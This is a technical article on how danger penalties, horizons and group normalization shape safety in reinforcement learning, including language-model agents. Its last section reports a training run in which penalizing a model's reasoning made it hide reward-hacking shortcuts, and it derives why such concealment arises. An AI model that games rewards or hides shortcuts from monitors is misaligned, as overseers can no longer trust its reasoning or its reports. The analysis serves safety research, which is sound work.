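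With a catastrophe penalty of 2,000, an agent would easily learn that the short route is worse than the long one. But when choosing between two equally dangerous routes that differed by one step, the noise from rare slips would hide the difference for tens of thousands of episodes. The fear penalty in the last row lowers the average return as much as a catastrophe penalty of 192.5 but adds no noise, because the agent receives nearly the same fear penalty each episode. This is the strongest practical reason to use a longer horizon instead of a larger penalty at the end, although the agent still has to learn F from rare catastrophes.

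Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the reward at all. In their system, the learned policy chooses goals, such as a speed, a lane position and which cars should go first. A separate, non-learned planner then looks for a path that meets fixed safety constraints. They demonstrated the system on a difficult merging maneuver but did not compare it with other methods.

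How high the penalty weight can usefully be set depends on whether safety conflicts with the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports tests on four tasks in which a separate network learned to predict penalties for unsafe actions. In two tasks, every penalty weight tested led to stable learning and fewer safety interventions. A simulated quadrotor task required a high weight, while a low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle was always between the start and the goal.

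### Experiments that vary weight or horizon

If a longer horizon adds weight, the best λ should fall as k rises. Testing this requires changing both settings together. *WorldGuide* (2026), which describes a method for training robots to avoid the boundary between success and failure, varies its reward weight and prediction horizon one at a time. Reducing the weight to 0.025 lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point, to 85.05%. Doubling the default weight to 0.2 lowered success by 3.3 points, as the robot gave up task success to stay away from the boundary. No horizon in the tested range lowered success by a comparable amount.

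Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, used a method closer to a fear penalty. Their agent predicts the near-term risk of a safety violation and subtracts this risk, multiplied by a weight, from its reward. They tested the method on insulin dosing for simulated patients and on robot navigation. When they varied the weight from 0 to 1, values between 0.05 and 0.20 gave some of the best combinations of reward and safety. A weight of 0 gave moderate reward and relatively poor safety.

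The effect did not grow steadily with the penalty weight. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a separate filter, which blocks any action whose predicted risk is above a limit, regardless of the weight. They also varied how much of the past the agent takes into account, but not how far ahead it predicts.

Thomas and colleagues searched over both the penalty weight and the horizon when they tuned the methods they compared with SMBPO. One of these methods, reward constrained policy optimization, lowers the reward according to a learned estimate of future failure. The estimate has its own discount factor, which acts as a horizon by making distant failures count for less. They first chose this factor from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 using a different method, then kept it fixed and tried penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The best weight was 10 for three robots and 1 for the fourth.

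Tuning in this order cannot show whether a different weight would have worked better with a different horizon. The range of horizons was also narrow. The estimate counts each failure at most twice with a discount factor of 0.5, and at most 3.3 times with 0.7. Going from the shortest horizon to the longest therefore changes the total penalty by a factor of less than two, while each step in the weight changes it tenfold.

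## What changes when the agent is a language model

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that search the web, edit files and run programs. The state is all the text so far, including tool output, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Common training methods keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, give each attempt a single score, and rescale the scores of attempts at the same prompt. Each of these practices changes the effect of a danger penalty.

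### Penalties that lower the odds but never reach zero

Training usually starts from a model that already writes well, called the reference model. To keep the new model from drifting too far, the trainer maximizes

average score − β × average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here y is a complete attempt, π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the new model and the reference model, and both averages are over attempts by the new model. The number β sets the strength of the tie. To find the optimum, let r(y) be the score of an attempt and define

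π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × average of ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

The last average is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. A penalty λ on a behavior therefore multiplies the odds of that behavior by exp(−λ/β), provided the behavior doesn't affect the task score. If the reference model shows the behavior in 1% of attempts, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the odds fall by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the rate drops to about 68 in a million. Lowering the rate to one in a million takes a λ of about 0.92, and no finite λ lowers it to zero.

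If the behavior raises the task score by Δ, the factor is exp((Δ − λ)/β). With Δ = 1 and the same λ of 0.5, the 1% behavior grows to 60%, because the penalty is only half the gain in task score. If a monitor detects the behavior half the time at random, the average penalty is 0.25. Without any gain in task score, the rate then falls only to 0.08%, twelve times as high as with perfect detection. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when violations increase reward even after penalties, training can favor treating safety rules as obstacles to circumvent.

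The two-route example has a single choice, so the same formula applies to the routes' expected returns. The table assumes β = 1 and a reference model that takes each route half the time.

| Catastrophe cost P | Short route, no tie | Short route, with the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 97.9% |
| 192.5 | Any share is optimal | 50% |
| 200 | Never | 46% |
| 400 | Never | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Never | 0.00001% |

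Without the tie, catastrophe penalties of 200 and 1,000 have the same effect. With it, the agent's behavior changes gradually around the old threshold. The agent still takes the short route 46% of the time at a penalty of 200, and every further increase lowers that share. The tie also helps a designer who accepts catastrophe in 1% of episodes and so wants the agent to take the short route 50.25% of the time. A penalty of 192.0 now makes that mixture the only optimum, which no penalty could do without the tie.

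These are derived results, and a theorem for a closely related case supports them. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that earn a bonus for randomness, or entropy. The bonus is equivalent to tying the agent to a reference policy that chooses every action equally often, and its weight, the "temperature", plays the role of β. In this setting, the optimal policy always gives unsafe actions some probability, so no finite penalty reproduces the best safe policy exactly, but a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every state is safe, so an agent that always takes it never fails. That guarantee applies to a language model only if it always picks its most likely output instead of sampling.

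The researchers tested the theory on a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row and a goal along the right edge, where each step has a reward of −1. Larger penalties made the policies safer and higher temperatures made them less safe. A high enough temperature made the policy unsafe under any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. When the researchers fenced off the cliff so the agent could not fall, higher temperatures moved its most likely path farther from the edge, because cells beside the fence offer fewer actions and so less randomness. In a simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for falling, higher temperatures made the most likely actions more robust to disturbances, but some agents learned to stand still.

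A language model's reference policy is much better than random, so a strong tie to it isn't necessarily dangerous. The tie weakens the effect of the penalty, but also the incentive to misbehave. If the reference produces a behavior 1% of the time, and that behavior gains 0.3 in task score and carries no penalty, its frequency rises to 17% with β = 0.1 but only to 1.3% with β = 1. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that allows β = 0, which removes the tie and brings back the hard thresholds.

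A large penalty weight can look like a guarantee of safety when a chat model is tested. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares a fixed weight of λ = 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10 during training. With the smaller weight, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, moved into the safe region. With λ = 30, every response was in the safe region, but many became much less helpful because the penalty also discouraged borderline answers. A policy that is optimal under a soft penalty can still pass such a test, since its violations may be too rare to appear in the sample.

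A penalty on the average cost per token also lets a model offset one grave error with a lot of harmless text. If the average may be at most 1, a 200-token answer can contain one token with a cost of 200, provided the others have a cost of zero. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues discuss this problem in *The Weakest Link* (2026), which covers small models that learn to reason from a larger one. They require the average to stay within the limit at every point in the answer, so later text cannot offset an earlier breach. They prove that no constant penalty weight reproduces this rule in every problem. Their own method imposes a fixed penalty as soon as an answer breaks the limit, but their proof that it satisfies the rule with certainty applies only as the penalty grows without bound.

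### One score for the whole attempt

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of attempts and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, called the advantage, applies to every token in the attempt, and a positive advantage makes those tokens more likely.

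*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this uniform credit by assuming that all reward arrives at the end, without discounting. A filler word then gets as much credit as the decisive step. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that this rewards harmful steps in successful attempts and penalizes useful steps in failed ones.

Adding a danger potential to the score of each attempt has no effect on learning, whereas in the earlier examples it at least delayed the switch to the short route. Without discounting, and with a potential of zero at the end, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. Every attempt in the group starts from the same prompt, so every score shifts by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. Suppose F is 0.1 at the prompt and λ is 40. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 become 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the advantages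 are −1, −1, 1 and 1 either way.

As in *RECREG*, the cancellation fails if the code uses a discount factor in the shaping term but sums the scores without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, each step that begins and ends in states with F = 0.5 then adds 0.005 to the score, so 100 such steps add 0.5. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates a similar bonus for navigation agents that stand still far from their goal. As before, the cancellation also fails if the potential isn't zero when the episode ends.

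### Potentials as credit for single steps

A potential can still affect learning if the trainer gives each step its own credit, and the effect depends on how much of the future that credit includes. If a step gets credit for all the shaping terms from that point on, those terms add up to −Φ(s), where s is the state before the step. As before, this doesn't favor any action, though it can reduce the noise in learning.

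If a step instead gets credit only for the immediate change in potential, the agent resembles the shortsighted one described earlier, because the penalty for entering d1 counts against the short route but the later refund doesn't count in its favor. The invariance theorem no longer applies, and with F = 1 in danger states, the agent favors the long route at the start if λ exceeds 3.83.

Several methods use potential differences this way to guide language-model agents, although their potentials measure progress rather than danger. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from the statistics of attempts grouped by a shared state and turns one-step differences into advantages. *TACO* (2026) has the model give a test answer before and after it uses a tool. The signal for the tool use is the change in correctness, so it is positive when a wrong answer becomes right and negative when a right answer becomes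 wrong. *TACO* cites the invariance theorem to support this form of signal but does not claim the theorem's guarantee, because GRPO rescales the signal and the test answer only approximates the value of a state.

Potentials that change during training can also cause problems for language models. In *Length Value Model* (2026), a network predicts how much text remains at each token, and this prediction is used as the potential. To avoid these problems, the paper recommends training the network beforehand and keeping it fixed.

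As in the two-route example, the refund at the end of an episode can make a fatal step look good. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the potential rises as the agent approaches its goal and is zero when an episode ends. Halfway there, stepping into lava earns about 0.5, because it ends the episode, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The paper predicts more deaths early in training. A tool-using agent with a danger potential would face the same incentive if an irreversible mistake ended the attempt.

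### How normalization can cancel the weight

Suppose that eight attempts at a prompt earn the same task score and that one of them incurs a penalty λ. The penalty lowers the group's average by λ/8, which leaves the penalized attempt 7λ/8 below it. Dividing that gap by the group's standard deviation, √7 × λ/8, gives the penalized attempt an advantage of −√7, or −2.65. The other seven attempts get 0.38 each. Because λ cancels, a penalty of 0.001 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1,000. Some programs divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives −2.47, and many add a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only if λ is also tiny.

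In such groups, normalization pushes against a rare behavior as hard, on average, as an unnormalized penalty of 2.65 would. With β = 0.1, the optimum would multiply the behavior's odds by exp(−26.5), regardless of the penalty weight the designer chose. Training is unlikely to get that far, because it can penalize only behavior it samples. A behavior that occurs in 1% of samples is absent from 92% of groups of eight, and one that occurs in 0.007% of samples appears in about one group in 1,800.

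If task scores differ, the penalty weight matters again, but its effect is not proportional to its size. The table shows the advantages in a group with four failures, three clean successes and one success that involved a violation. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

| λ | Failure | Clean success | Success with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.94 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
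| 1 | −0.77 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −2.62 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −2.65 |

At λ = 0.5, training still encourages the violation. At λ = 100, it strongly discourages the violation, but it also encourages failures almost as much as clean successes, so the model learns little about the task from the group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found the same loss of information when a trainer adds up several rewards. If one of two attempts scores 0, the advantages are the same whether the other satisfies one goal or two. They propose normalizing each reward within the group before adding the results. In the group from the table, a violation weight of w would then give failures an advantage of −1 + 0.38w, clean successes 1 + 0.38w and the violation 1 − 2.65w. The difference between clean success and failure stays at 2 for any w, and training discourages the violation once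 w exceeds 0.38. *GDPO* then rescales all advantages across the batch, so a very large weight would still shrink the task signal.

In a test on tool use, small models received one reward for correct tool calls and another for the required format. Normalizing the two rewards separately raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When the division by the standard deviation was simply left out instead, the model never learned the format.

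Even then, the weights didn't always have the intended effect. In a mathematics experiment, the model was rewarded separately for correct answers and short ones. Halving the weight on shortness changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, with either kind of normalization. Liu and colleagues think this happened because shortness is much easier to learn than correctness. Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. With separate normalization, this raised accuracy on these problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

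### Learned weights after separate normalization

Girgis and colleagues studied the problem for safety constraints with learned multipliers and showed that normalizing the combined score changes each weight from λ to λ × σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of the penalized cost in the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. The weight on one constraint therefore depends on every other part of the score. Their remedy is also to normalize the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. They note that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective. For instance, a single violation is still penalized by 2.65 times its weight in a group of eight attempts, and by 3.87 times in a group of sixteen.

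The first test used a grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. With the combined score normalized, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. This is expected from the derivation, since normalization can turn a small penalty into a full-sized one. With separate normalization, the agent used the risk it was allowed, and training was more stable.

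They also trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, aiming to satisfy each constraint in 99% of cases. The table shows results on difficult real scenes.

| Training | Left the drivable area | At-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.1% | 4.7% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights, combined score | 37.5% | 10.9% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
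| Learned weights, combined score | 11.3% | 4.5% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Learned weights, separate normalization | 7.2% | 4.3% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Learned weights, no group normalization (PPO-Lagrangian) | 10.9% | 1.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With equal fixed weights, the model made more progress along the route but became less safe than before reinforcement learning. Separate normalization gave the best overall score here, though it fell well short of the 99% target for staying in the drivable area. PPO-Lagrangian, which compares each attempt to a learned value function instead of to other attempts, had far fewer collisions and scored slightly higher on a second, synthetic set of scenes. Avoiding group normalization is therefore a serious alternative, though it requires training another network.

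Training with a reward that dropped to zero after any violation gave an overall score of 0.612, lower than before reinforcement learning. Making one reward conditional on another helped in the mathematics experiment, but here it removed the learning signal from every attempt with a violation, however good the rest of the attempt was.

### Safety penalties for agents that use tools

*RUBAS* (2026) trains tool-using agents on four scores: the safety of the tool choice, the tool's inputs, and the response, plus helpfulness. It reports better safety across several benchmarks and models with no loss of usefulness. Removing either the separate scores or the reinforcement learning made the results worse. These results support judging intermediate actions as well as final answers, but they don't isolate the effect of a penalty weight.

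In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares whole attempts, including tool calls and written reasoning, so it can penalize an unsafe action even if the final answer looks harmless. It awards up to 3 points for safe and appropriate behavior. The agent earns up to 2 more for correct formatting and loses points at a rate of one per 400 tokens beyond the first 400 in any turn. A 1,600-token turn therefore loses 3 points, the full range of the safety score, so a long and careful refusal could score lower than a short unsafe action.

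A robot experiment provides clearer evidence that the weight matters. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and it adjusts the weight on safety costs during training. When the researchers removed this adjustment in a test on one task, the robot completed the task in 68.0% of runs but safely in only 46.0%, so about a third of its successes were unsafe. When they removed the reward for progress instead, both figures fell to 3.0%.

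Small penalties can also help an agent learn. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two otherwise identical agents, one of which lost a fortieth of the success reward for each action that the environment didn't allow. The penalized agent explored more widely and later succeeded more often. The paper uses PPO, which doesn't normalize rewards within groups of attempts. GRPO does, so in a group where no attempt succeeded, it would scale up the same small penalty until it affected training about as much as the success reward normally does.

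*The Cost of Failure* (2026) also targets faulty actions, because errors that stay in an agent's history make later success less likely. It scores each attempt by the share of tool calls that are valid and normalizes this score separately from task success. In one example, an agent without this training got stuck repeating an invalid action, while the trained agent finished the task without any invalid actions.

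### Penalizing a sign of misconduct

A danger estimate for a language model might draw on what the model writes before it acts, since many models reason in text and sometimes state that they intend to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident at Google that shows the risk of this approach. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main passage on them.

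Terms related to hacking, used as a measure of openly discussed shortcuts, appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% in mentioned shortcuts is much smaller than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms.

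In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, remarks about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which may have happened anyway because shortcuts earned reward.

The formula for a soft optimum shows how such a pattern can arise. The table starts from a reference model that takes shortcuts in 1% of attempts and leaves 11.2% of those shortcuts unmentioned, with β = 0.1. These rates are derived rather than measured.

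| Reward | Mentioned shortcuts | Unmentioned shortcuts | Share unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.89% | 0.11% | 11% |
| Shortcuts earn 0.3 | 15.0% | 1.9% | 11% |
| Shortcuts earn 0.3, mentioning one costs 0.5 | 0.12% | 2.2% | 95% |
| Shortcuts earn 0.3, taking one costs 0.5 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 11% |

Penalizing the mention of a shortcut reduces the total shortcut rate from 17% to 2.3%, but someone who reads the reasoning would then find only one shortcut in twenty. No larger penalty can push the total below 2.2%, because unmentioned shortcuts still earn reward. Penalizing the shortcut reduces mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts equally and leaves the reasoning as informative as before, but it requires a detector that recognizes shortcuts from the model's actions or their results.

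Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* reads the reasoning, so it could create the same pressure. A designer can reduce the risk by computing F only from tool calls and their effects, and using the reasoning only for monitoring. The agent may still learn dangerous actions that F doesn't detect, but the reasoning is then more likely to reveal them.
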